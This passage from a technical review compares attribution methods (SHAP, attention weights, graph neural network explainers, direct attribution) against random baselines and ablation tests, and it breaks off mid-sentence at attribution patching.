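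Zhou and colleagues tried to make the conditions more natural by letting the new labels partly match the bird species. A model could then use both the bird and the artefact, so the artefact no longer had a single correct share of the attribution. For a nearly perfect model, the Shapley formula gives only a minimum share of 1.5 − r, where r is the probability that a label stayed the same. If r is 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as they should, but its scores for the other artefacts did not, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

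SHAP's success with watermarks did not carry over even to other artefacts planted in the same photographs, which is a reason to doubt that it would carry over to natural features. Failures may not carry over either. A slightly wrong baseline may matter more in AttributionLab than in a trained network, because AttributionLab's colour detectors respond only to exact values. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, researchers train a similar model that has to use a known feature and check that the attribution method finds it. Their results suggest that this feature should resemble the suspected flaw as closely as possible.

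## Attention weights compared with the effect of changing the input

Attention weights are unusual among attribution scores because the model itself computes and uses them every time it runs. Researchers have argued for years about whether they explain its predictions. In the beer-review experiment, attention was no higher on the informative articles than on the uninformative ones. In most tests with a random control, attention scored above random, though often only slightly, and in a few it scored below.

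### What an attention weight measures

An attention layer combines the vectors for the words in a text into a weighted sum. Each word i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines its weight, and a value vector vᵢ, which goes into the sum. For a query vector q, the layer computes

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

where d is the number of entries in each key vector. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of the credit for the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe another reason for their appeal. Early visualisations showed attention linking words in ways that matched grammar, such as "baked" to "cake", and this suggested that the weights revealed how a model processes a sentence.

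But a weight does not depend on the size of the value vector it multiplies. Suppose word A has a weight of 0.9 and word B has a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors are the single numbers 0.01 and 5. The output is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.509. A's weight is nine times B's, but A contributes only 0.009 of the output, so setting its value to zero would change little. One remedy listed in *Order in the Court* (2021) is to consider the size of the vectors as well as the weights.

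The effect of removing A also depends on what happens to its weight. If the experimenter deletes A and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, B's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and the output rises to 5. Deleting B in the same way lowers the output to 0.01, a much smaller change. A's main effect was to draw weight away from B. The attention ranking therefore matches the effects of deletion, even though B contributes more to the original output.

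### The experiments of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which read text word by word, on 12 tasks. Each network had a single attention layer. The authors compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out effects, the changes in output when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Like Spearman's coefficient, it averages 0 for random rankings.

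The average correlation with leave-one-out effects ranged from −0.01 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. Most were weak but above random. The lowest came from bAbI task 2, a set of artificial stories with questions that require two facts, where attention was no better than random on average. However, the correlation was statistically significant for 27% of the questions, far more than the 5% expected by chance. Because the average was near zero, some of these correlations must have been negative. If they were roughly normally distributed, the correlation was significantly negative for about one question in eight.

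Jain and Wallace also tried to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. In one negative film review, the trained model attended strongly to "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they found weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by 0.01 or less. Medical records that the model classed as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights for these records changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

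In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the others, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their main models, each weight applied to a whole sentence. In 8.7% of cases on questions from Yahoo Answers, zeroing the highest weight changed the class but zeroing a random one did not, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. On three sets of reviews, these figures were 7.6% to 12.2% and at most about 5%. In 84% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, zeroing either weight left the class unchanged.

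They then zeroed weights one after another until the class changed. Following the attention ranking often took fewer steps than a random order, so attention was again weak but above random. Ranking the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight usually worked better. The encoder mixes information between words before the attention layer, and in models without one, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace similarly found much higher correlations when each word's vector contained no information about its neighbours. A high weight on a mixed vector may reflect a word other than the one in that position.

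### What alternative weights can show

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the argument from alternative weights. They say that attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one. The average film review in the experiment has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number. Many different sets of 179 weights add up to 1 and produce that same number. With word values of 2, 0 and 1, for example, the weights (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give an output of 1. A model with the first set of weights still relies on the first word.

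Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without checking that any trained model would produce them. They instead trained complete second models to copy the first model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four datasets they tried, though the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. They concede that this result should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful account of a model.

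They tested whether the attention weights contained useful information by transferring them to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (F1, a measure of accuracy) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a second model trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore identify words that are useful for the task. As with ROAR, though, their usefulness to another network is only indirect evidence of what the original network relied on.

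Their simplest test was to retrain the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On a task that separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention adds little to the model's performance on this task, so its weights can explain little about the predictions. This may be why Jain and Wallace found a correlation of just 0.06 between attention weights and leave-one-out scores for the baseball posts.

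Alternative attention weights show that an attention map is not unique, but they don't show how it compares with a random ranking. That comparison requires running the same test on both rankings.

### ERASER

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made this comparison on seven text tasks. For a text x, a predicted class j and a set of selected words r, they define

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

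sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

where m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j. Removing important words should lower the probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should lower it very little, so low sufficiency is good. They average both measures over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The random figures are averages over ten runs. There are no error bars, so the last column treats differences of 0.01 or less as ties.

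| Task | Comprehensiveness, attention / random | Sufficiency, attention / random | Attention compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews (sentiment) | 0.129 / 0.058 | 0.097 / 0.330 | Above on both |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 / 0.029 | 0.052 / 0.081 | Tied, weakly above |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 / 0.072 | 0.217 / 0.224 | No better |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.037 / 0.034 | 0.122 / 0.122 | No better |
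| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −0.002 / −0.001 | −0.023 / −0.026 | No better |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.010 / 0.000 | 0.022 / 0.005 | Tied, below |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.105 / 0.081 | 0.583 / 0.487 | Weakly above, below |

Attention's clearest worse-than-random result is its sufficiency score on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Keeping the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.583, while keeping random words lowered it by 0.487. The texts average only 16 words, so most selections contain just a few. A speculative explanation is that attention concentrates on one of the two sentences, which may leave the model nothing to compare, whereas a random selection could include words from both. LIME did better than random on the same model, with a drop of 0.389.

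The BoolQ result is weaker evidence because the classifier was poor, with an F1 of 0.471, and removing random words had no measurable effect on it. Attention still matched the evidence people had marked in the texts far better than random scores did (0.525 against 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a reader would probably have found these explanations convincing.

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven tasks, but its lead over attention may come partly from the test, because LIME and comprehensiveness both rely on the model's outputs for texts with missing words. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods on one sentiment classifier and found that any of them could score highest, depending on how the test altered the text. Leave-one-out came first when the test deleted words. A method that averages over plausible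 substitutes came first when the test swapped in such substitutes, and the third method came first when the test replaced unimportant words with padding.

### Masking words and retraining

Attention did better in Madsen and colleagues' repeated mask-and-retrain test. They score each method by taking the area between the random ranking's accuracy curve and the method's curve, then dividing it by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with every word masked. A score of 0% is equal to random, 100% means accuracy immediately falls to the level reached with every word masked, and a negative score is worse than random.

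Madsen and colleagues used the same eight datasets and type of recurrent network as Jain and Wallace, so the two studies can be compared directly. The first column of figures below shows Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out correlations, averaged over the classes in each dataset. The other two columns show Madsen and colleagues' scores.

| Dataset | Attention's correlation with leave-one-out | Attention, retraining score (%) | Integrated gradients, retraining score (%) |
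|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia records | 0.47 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes records | 0.43 | 66.5 | 11.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.34 | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| SST film reviews | 0.30 | 15.7 | 37.8 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.29 | 36.5 | −13.9 |
| bAbI task 1 | 0.16 | 66.5 | 59.1 |
| bAbI task 2 | −0.01 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| bAbI task 3 | 0.26 | 77.7 | 25.9 |

Attention never scored below random, though it was weak on the anemia records (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.5) and fairly weak on SST. On SNLI, integrated gradients and gradient times input did score below random, at −13.9 and −10.7, and neither confidence interval includes zero. When Madsen and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with RoBERTa, a transformer, integrated gradients became the best method on SNLI, at 56.7, but scored −27.9 on bAbI task 3.

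Madsen and colleagues point to label leakage as one cause of poor scores. Masking "bad" only in negative reviews makes any remaining "bad" evidence of a positive review, as with the red patch in the bird example. Attention should be less prone to this problem because its weights have no sign and the model computes them without knowing the correct label.

Across the eight datasets, the first two columns have a rank correlation of about −0.7, so attention tended to do better in one study on the datasets where it did worse in the other. On bAbI task 2, attention weights had no correlation with leave-one-out effects on average, yet masking the words they ranked highest greatly reduced performance. One likely reason is that Kendall's coefficient counts every pair of words equally. Most words in a bAbI story are irrelevant to the question, so their order is mostly noise. The retraining test mainly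 depends on whether the few decisive words are near the top, and Madsen and colleagues saw the largest drops after masking the first 10% or 20%. A near-zero correlation over a whole text is therefore weak evidence that attention ranks the wrong words highest. However, this comparison covers only eight datasets, and the retrained models are not the ones that produced the original weights.

### Attention in large language models

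The networks in these early studies gave each word or sentence one final attention weight. A large language model has many layers, each with many attention heads that compute separate weights, so a user must first decide how to combine them. The simplest method is to average over the heads, while attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers. Madsen and colleagues left out RoBERTa's attention because there was no single accepted way to combine the weights. In Wu and colleagues' vision transformers, raw attention scored low on SaCo but above random.

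Averaging attention weights over heads can hide large differences between them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the cases with the strongest pressure to use it, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Average attention therefore didn't predict the outcome, although attention in individual heads might have. The comparison didn't include a random ranking, so it can't show whether attention is better or worse than chance. To find out what a particular head does, researchers usually switch it off and measure the effect.

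Attention maps are still used as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends them for a model that predicts which laws apply to a case, and checks them by removing the sentences with the most attention. A change in the model's output supports the explanation only to the extent that removing other sentences changes the prediction less.

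Reasoning models write out a series of steps before answering, which raises a similar question about longer units of text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of scoring how much each step depends on earlier ones. The paper's own method, AttriCoT, removes one earlier step at a time, measures the change in the log probability of each later step, and fits a linear model to the results. Thought Anchors also hides one step at a time but measures the change in the model's predictions for all possible next tokens. The prompting method has a language model rank the steps. The attention-based method sets a step's attention weights to zero in one layer and estimates the effect with a short network that skips the later layers. It therefore measures the effect of an intervention and doesn't test raw attention.

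The evaluation removes up to 20% of the steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how far the log probability of the later step falls. The table gives the area under the curve of this drop for school mathematics problems, and higher is better. The prompting figures are for GPT-OSS-120B with a worked example in the prompt.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
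|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors (no log transform) | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Prompting | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention-based (untrained) | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |

The attention-based method reached only 35% to 47% of AttriCoT's score, even though Wei and colleagues report results for the layer where it worked best. But AttriCoT has an advantage because it removes steps and measures log probabilities, just as the evaluation does. The comparison also has no random ranking, so a score of 58 could be above or below chance. Removing steps in random order would show which, without further attribution.

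### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deletion is a particular problem for autoregressive language models, which learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. They are normally trained on intact text, so deleting words causes more distribution shift than it does for BERT and similar models, which are trained on text with masked words.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered texts become unfamiliar to the model, meaning less probable under the model than 99% of the original sentences. For an off-the-shelf version of Gemma-2b, erasing the top-ranked tokens made 20% to 81% of film-review sentences unfamiliar, depending on the attribution method. Replacing those tokens with a mask symbol made at least 93% unfamiliar. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned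 on the task, hardly any altered sentences were unfamiliar.

Their solution is to have a second language model rewrite the marked words:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by their importance to the model's prediction.
2. The experimenter blanks out the top 10%.
3. The second model, the editor, fills the blanks with fluent text meant to produce a different label.
4. If the prediction does not change, the experimenter blanks out another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

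A faithful method should need fewer blanks. The rewritten texts were much more natural to the off-the-shelf model, with between 1% and 11% of them unfamiliar to it. The attribution methods ranked similarly with all three editors. For the off-the-shelf model, these rankings agreed poorly with those from deletion and masking.

Even with natural text, some methods did no better than random. For the fine-tuned model on film-review sentences, random rankings needed blanks in 44% to 46% of the tokens. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, also needed 44% to 46%. Ranking by gradient size did clearly better, needing only 32% to 36%. The result for integrated gradients may be partly due to a rough calculation, since Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged the gradient over only 5 points, compared with 50 in Madsen and colleagues' study.

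No method consistently beat random for the off-the-shelf model on news articles. Ranking by gradient size required 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points more blanks than random ranking across all three editors. This is nominally worse than random, but the test used only 200 articles and the gaps have no error bars, so it is safer to call the result no better than random.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test attention weights, although their procedure would work with any ranking of the tokens. The procedure also makes it harder for a method to score above the random control, because the editor receives the target label and can fill any blanks with strongly positive or negative words. It can therefore sometimes change the prediction without replacing the words the model originally relied on.

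## Explanations of graph neural networks compared with random subgraphs

An explanation of a graph neural network is usually a subgraph, so the natural control is a random subgraph of the same size. Most explanations score higher than this control in most tests, but some score far lower.

### Explanations and fidelity scores

A graph consists of nodes, such as atoms, joined by edges, such as chemical bonds. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom. In each layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds or averages the messages, and uses the result to update its numbers. After three layers, a node's numbers depend on everything within three steps of it. To classify a whole graph, the network adds or averages the numbers of all the nodes and bases its prediction on the result.

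Several methods choose the edges or nodes that make up an explanation. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until a few edges are enough to preserve the prediction. PGExplainer trains a second network to produce such weights. SubgraphX searches for an important connected subgraph. Researchers have also adapted Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and other methods from image classification.

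Two fidelity scores are standard. If f is the probability of the predicted class, G the whole graph and S the explanation, they are

Fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

Fidelity− = f(G) − f(S alone)

Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are other names for the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores used for text, so a good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−.

For example, suppose a graph has six edges, three forming a triangle and three forming a tail attached to it. A network assigns the class "contains a triangle" a probability of 0.9 if the triangle is complete and 0.1 otherwise. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six edges.

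| Three edges chosen | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The triangle | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two edges of the triangle and one of the tail | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The tail | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average of all 20 choices | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On Fidelity+, the correct explanation barely beats a random one, because removing any edge of the triangle destroys it. Fidelity− separates them clearly.

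A correct explanation can score below a random one. Suppose the six edges form two triangles that share a corner, and the network needs only one triangle. An explanation that selects one triangle has a perfect Fidelity− of 0, but its Fidelity+ is also 0 because the other triangle remains. Removing three random edges usually breaks both triangles, so random explanations have an average Fidelity+ of 0.72.

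### Seven results below random in a survey

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared seven explainers with random edge scores on six datasets. Each explanation contained 30% of the graph. One explainer did not apply to one dataset, which left 41 comparisons per metric. The explainers scored below random in seven comparisons on Fidelity+ and one on Fidelity−.

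The seven cases come from three datasets. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain. In BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random network with either a house shape or a ring of five nodes attached, and the task is to tell which. In BA-Shapes, the task is to classify individual nodes by their position in an attached house shape. The last column of the table is Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−. Researchers still use this combined score, for instance in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026).

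| Explainer and dataset | Fidelity+, explainer / random | Fidelity−, explainer / random | Difference, explainer / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, BA-2Motifs | 0.216 / 0.490 | 0.418 / 0.539 | −0.20 / −0.05 |
| DeepLIFT, BA-Shapes | 0.041 / 0.188 | 0.279 / 0.257 | −0.24 / −0.07 |
| GNN-GI, BA-2Motifs | 0.047 / 0.490 | 0.519 / 0.539 | −0.47 / −0.05 |
| GNN-GI, BA-Shapes | 0.172 / 0.188 | 0.132 / 0.257 | 0.04 / −0.07 |
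| PGExplainer, BA-2Motifs | 0.113 / 0.490 | 0.023 / 0.539 | 0.09 / −0.05 |
| GNNExplainer, BBBP | 0.106 / 0.121 | 0.165 / 0.217 | −0.06 / −0.10 |
| GNN-LRP, BBBP | 0.086 / 0.121 | 0.175 / 0.217 | −0.09 / −0.10 |

Only the first three cases remain below random on the combined score. PGExplainer's result on BA-2Motifs resembles the example with two triangles. Its Fidelity+ is far below random, but its Fidelity− is the best of all the explainers on that dataset. The explanation and the rest of the graph each seem to be enough to produce the original prediction.

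DeepLIFT on BA-Shapes is the only case below random on both scores, though narrowly on the second. DeepLIFT was designed for ordinary neural networks, and Yuan and colleagues say it fails because it ignores the structure of the graph. They also measured how well the explainers located the planted shapes, using the area under the ROC curve, where chance gives 0.5. DeepLIFT scored 0.57 on BA-Shapes and 0.42 on BA-Community, a similar dataset.

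GNN-GI applies gradient times input to graphs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its results depend heavily on the properties of the input graphs. The survey's tables have no error bars, so scores slightly below random, such as 0.106 against 0.121, are best read as no better than random. The same applies to some scores slightly above random, such as GNNExplainer's 0.095 against 0.092 on graphs made from film reviews.

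### Networks designed to explain themselves

Some graph networks produce an explanation as part of their calculation. GISST learns to focus on a small subgraph. ProtGNN and PIGNN compare the input with stored prototypes (typical examples or parts of examples) and return the matching part of the graph. One might expect such explanations to be faithful by design.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. They used four datasets and added a third score, unfaithfulness, which measures how far the predicted class probabilities shift when only the explanation is kept, so lower is better. Of the 42 comparisons their results allow, the explanation did better than the random subgraph in 27, worse in 10 and the same in 5.

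Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Christiansen and colleagues write that GISST was the best method on the BaMS dataset but still had an unfaithfulness 45% worse than random. In their table, however, the gap of about that size is on BBBP, where GISST scored 0.22 and random subgraphs 0.15. On BaMS, GISST scored 0.11, slightly better than the 0.13 for random subgraphs. The BBBP result is also uncertain, because GISST's standard deviation over five runs was 0.15. That makes the standard error about 0.07, as large as the gap, so it is safer to call GISST no better than random on that dataset.

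The clearest failure is PIGNN+P, one of two versions of PIGNN, on BA-2Motifs. The network classified every graph correctly, but its explanations were below random on all three scores:

- Unfaithfulness was 0.50, against 0.42 for random subgraphs.
- Keeping only the explanation lowered accuracy by 0.59, against 0.50.
- Removing the explanation lowered accuracy by 0.01, against 0.50.

These gaps are several standard errors wide. The network classified almost all the graphs correctly without the part that supposedly explained its predictions, but only about 41% of them when given that part alone. The earlier image studies did not find such a consistent failure across both kinds of test, although this result comes from a single dataset and one way of removing parts of a graph.

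Christiansen and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that these networks reason with prototypes, so their explanations are faithful at that level. Translating a matched prototype into particular nodes and edges is inexact and can make the explanation less faithful. They leave a detailed analysis for later work.

Their study also shows why faithfulness scores need a random baseline. On MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, ProtGNN had an unfaithfulness of 0.00, the best possible score, but so did random subgraphs.

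### Fragments and small graphs

Removing part of a graph causes distribution shift, as it does with images. The problem may be worse for graphs because an edge can't be slightly blurred. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) points out that a network trained on connected graphs may perform poorly on fragments.

Random edges tend to be scattered across the graph. Removing them can break the graph in many places, so the random control is hard to beat on Fidelity+. Keeping only those edges leaves disconnected pieces, so the control is easy to beat on Fidelity−. This would explain why Yuan and colleagues found seven results below random on Fidelity+ and only one on Fidelity−. A random connected subgraph would be a fairer control for explainers that select connected regions. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) includes a control closer to this, a random subgraph around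 the node whose classification is being explained.

The network may also assign all damaged graphs to the same class. When Christiansen and colleagues kept or removed random subgraphs in the PIGNN+P experiment, accuracy fell by exactly 0.50 on average, with no variation between runs. This would happen if the two classes were equally common and the network put every damaged graph in one of them, because it would still classify graphs from that class correctly and misclassify the rest. The random scores of 0.49 and 0.54 in the survey look similar. If damaged graphs do all end up in one class, the random control on BA-2Motifs mainly measures whether a graph is damaged enough for the network to default to that class.

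Size also matters, even without damage, because a network that adds up the values of all the nodes in a graph gets a smaller total from a smaller graph. If five nodes out of 30 form the planted shape and all the nodes have similar values, keeping only the shape reduces the total to about a sixth. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) found that the correct explanation often gets a poor fidelity score on this kind of network. They also warn that Fidelity− favours larger explanations, since keeping more of the graph tends to preserve the prediction. Their benchmark covers twelve explainers and eight types of network, but it ranks the explainers against each other, so it can't show which ones score below random.

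In one experiment, Longa and colleagues attached one, two, or three to four star shapes to random networks and trained graph neural networks to tell these three classes apart. The trained networks were at least 99% accurate. But when given only the stars, every network classified the input as "three or four", even if there was just one star. An explainer that selected exactly the planted stars would therefore look correct but fail the Fidelity− test on two of the three classes.

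### Evidence other than the planted shape

The networks in that experiment evidently used more than the stars. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued more generally that a planted shape may not be the evidence a network uses. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of the problems they identified.

A network that has to distinguish houses from rings needs to recognise only one of them. It can learn to detect houses and use a bias term, a constant built into its output, to predict "ring" whenever it finds none. The ring then plays no part in that prediction, so no faithful explainer would select it. Longa and colleagues saw signs of this in several datasets and call it laziness. They consider explanations of the default class (here, "ring") useless and potentially misleading.

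A network may also need only part of the planted shape to classify a graph. In one of Longa and colleagues' datasets, the shape is a three-by-three grid of nodes, but a single square identifies the class because the rest of the graph contains no squares. An explainer that correctly selects one square would appear to miss most of the grid.

The opposite error is also possible, because an explainer can score well by picking a node's nearest neighbours, without any information about the network. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that in some benchmarks, even a random node or edge can recover the supposedly correct explanation.

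Faber and colleagues proposed three artificial benchmarks to avoid these problems. In one, a node's label depends on its distance from the nearest infected node, so the evidence is the path between the two. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, instead changed the network's predictions. They linked each node that the network had misclassified to ten nodes with the correct label, then retrained the network. If it now classified a node correctly, they assumed that it was using the new links.

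On Cora, a network of scientific papers, this corrected 79 of 88 errors made by one type of graph network. GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes then included 84% of the added neighbours, compared with 32% for gradient times input and 25% for SmoothGrad. These tests had no random control. Choosing 20 of 80 nodes at random would find 25% of the added neighbours on average, so whether SmoothGrad beat chance depends on how many nodes the graph network could use for each prediction.

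### Deleting a link or blocking its message

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "removing an edge". An experimenter can delete the edge from the graph, so that the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours, or leave the edge in place and set its message to zero.

An explanation can score above or below random depending on whether the test deletes edges or blocks the messages they carry. Suppose node v averages a message of 6 from each of two neighbours, node w receives a message of 2 from its only neighbour, and the network adds the two results to output 8. Deleting one of v's edges leaves its average at 6 and the output at 8. Blocking the message instead counts it as 0, so v's average falls to 3 and the output to 5.

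| Edge removed | Drop in output if deleted | Drop in output if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either of the edges into v | 0 | 3 |
| The edge into w | 2 | 2 |
| Average for a random edge | 0.67 | 2.67 |

An explanation that selects one of v's edges scores below random if the test deletes edges and above random if it blocks messages. An explanation that selects the edge into w gets the opposite results.

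Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two kinds of removal are equivalent if the network sums its messages using weights that don't depend on other edges. GIN, a common type of graph network, works this way. In GCN, the weights depend on how many neighbours each node has, and in GATv2 they come from attention, so deleting one edge changes the weights of others.

To measure the practical effect, they used integrated gradients to rank the edges for each prediction in two ways. One ranking was based on the effect of gradually deleting an edge, and the other on the effect of gradually blocking its message. They scored both rankings with both kinds of removal, taking away up to half of the edges in ranked order. They trained 40 networks for each combination of dataset and network type.

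For GIN, the two kinds of removal gave the same output to within rounding error on all nine datasets. In 10 of the 11 usable combinations for GCN and GATv2, the advantage of one ranking over the other depended on the kind of removal. In nine, the order of the rankings reversed, with each scoring higher when the test used the same kind of removal as the ranking. Measuring the output differently changed these counts slightly, giving eight or nine reversals. Treating the two directions of each link as a single edge produced reversals in all 11 combinations.

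The result was weaker for GNNExplainer. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept its ranking fixed and changed only the kind of removal in the test, the score changed reliably in seven of the 11 combinations, favouring blocking in five and deletion in two. They then compared two versions of GNNExplainer, one built with each kind of removal, and each version scored higher under its own kind in only four combinations. They treat these results as exploratory because restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave quite different rankings.

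The study had no random ranking, so it shows how often the choice of removal method reverses a comparison between two explanations, but not how often it changes whether an explanation beats random, as in the example. The choice can't cause a below-random result on a GIN that adds up its messages, but it could on a GCN or GATv2. Repeating the test with the other kind of removal would show whether it did.

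### Repaired tests

Replacing the unselected information with realistic values can reduce distribution shift. Rathee and colleagues did this for node features, such as the words in a paper. They kept the features that an explanation selected, drew values for the rest from the whole dataset, and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same. Their control was an empty explanation, which selects no features.

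This test covered three citation networks and four types of graph network. Gradient times input matched the empty explanation's score to two decimals in all 12 cases, and plain gradients scored at most 0.02 higher. GNNExplainer scored between 0.51 and 0.73, compared with 0.15 to 0.42 for the empty explanation. Zorro, which comes from the same paper as this test, scored 0.96 or 0.97 in every case.

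Gradient times input could produce this tie even if it ranks features better than chance. The test keeps each original feature in proportion to its score and fills in the rest with a random value, so if all the scores are close to zero, it replaces almost everything, however the features are ranked. An empty explanation is also a weaker control than a random one of the same size, which would keep some of the original features.

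In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) adapted ROAR to graphs. They removed between 10% and 90% of the edges, highest-ranked first, and fine-tuned the network on the altered graphs rather than training a new one.

Without fine-tuning, the planted shape, which is supposed to be the correct answer, scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on most datasets. Random explanations scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and a deliberately reversed answer scored highest on a dataset of handwritten digits. By contrast, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that on three other datasets, scores similar to the two fidelity scores ranked explainers in much the same order as the planted answers did. Fidelity scores may therefore work on some datasets and fail on others.

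In a dataset of house and grid shapes, removing the uninformative edges before the others lowered the original network's accuracy, although it should have made no difference. After fine-tuning, removing them no longer changed the accuracy.

Fine-tuning changed which methods scored below random, but some still did. Random removal took away more informative edges than Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, PGExplainer and RCExplainer did. Amara and colleagues conclude that these methods are "not better than Random", but they also write that PGExplainer and RCExplainer do well on the same score, so the finding is firmer for the other three. GNNExplainer was competitive with the random control. In Yuan and colleagues' survey, Grad-CAM had beaten random on every dataset where it applied, and by much more than GNNExplainer.

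Random removal is hard to beat in this test. It lowered accuracy about as much as removing the planted answer did on all but one of the datasets with a known answer. Amara and colleagues think that informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few at random is enough to make the others much less useful. Even a perfect explainer might then only match random removal, and one that selects a slightly wrong region could score below it.

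## Scores for a model's internal parts compared with ablation

Attribution methods can also score the parts of a model, such as its layers or attention heads. Researchers check these scores by ablation, which means switching a part off or replacing its output and measuring the effect. Some tests have found strong negative correlations between the scores and the measured effects, but the two often measure different things, so a negative correlation does not necessarily mean the scores are wrong.

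### The residual stream and direct attribution

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it. At the last token, the stream ends up as

h = e + Σ (attnₗ + mlpₗ)

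where e is the token's starting vector and the sum runs over all layers. A reward model's rating is w·h + b, where w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. Multiplying out gives

rating = w·e + Σ (w·attnₗ + w·mlpₗ) + b

Direct attribution scores each part by its term in this sum. The terms add up to the rating exactly if a final normalisation step is treated as fixed. For an ordinary language model, w is usually the difference between the output vectors of two candidate words, and the sum is the gap between their logits (the scores that the model converts into word probabilities).

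A part can also affect the output by changing what later parts do, and direct attribution leaves this out. *Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes three effects of replacing a part's output:

- The direct effect comes from making the replacement only at the end of the model, after every later part has run on the original output.
- The total effect comes from making it where the output first enters the stream, so that later parts respond to the change.
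- The indirect effect comes from making it early and then restoring the original output at the end.

Ablation usually measures the total effect, which can be close to the direct effect. *Successor Heads* argues that the direct effect was the largest for the attention head it studied, which continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday".

### Activation patching and gradient approximations

In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies one part's output from one run into the other. Other versions of ablation replace the output with zero or with an average. Each part needs its own run. Nadaf reports that patching 64 parts took about 30 minutes for one pair of answers, while direct attribution took about 10 seconds.

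Attribution patching estimates the effects for all parts at once from a gradient:

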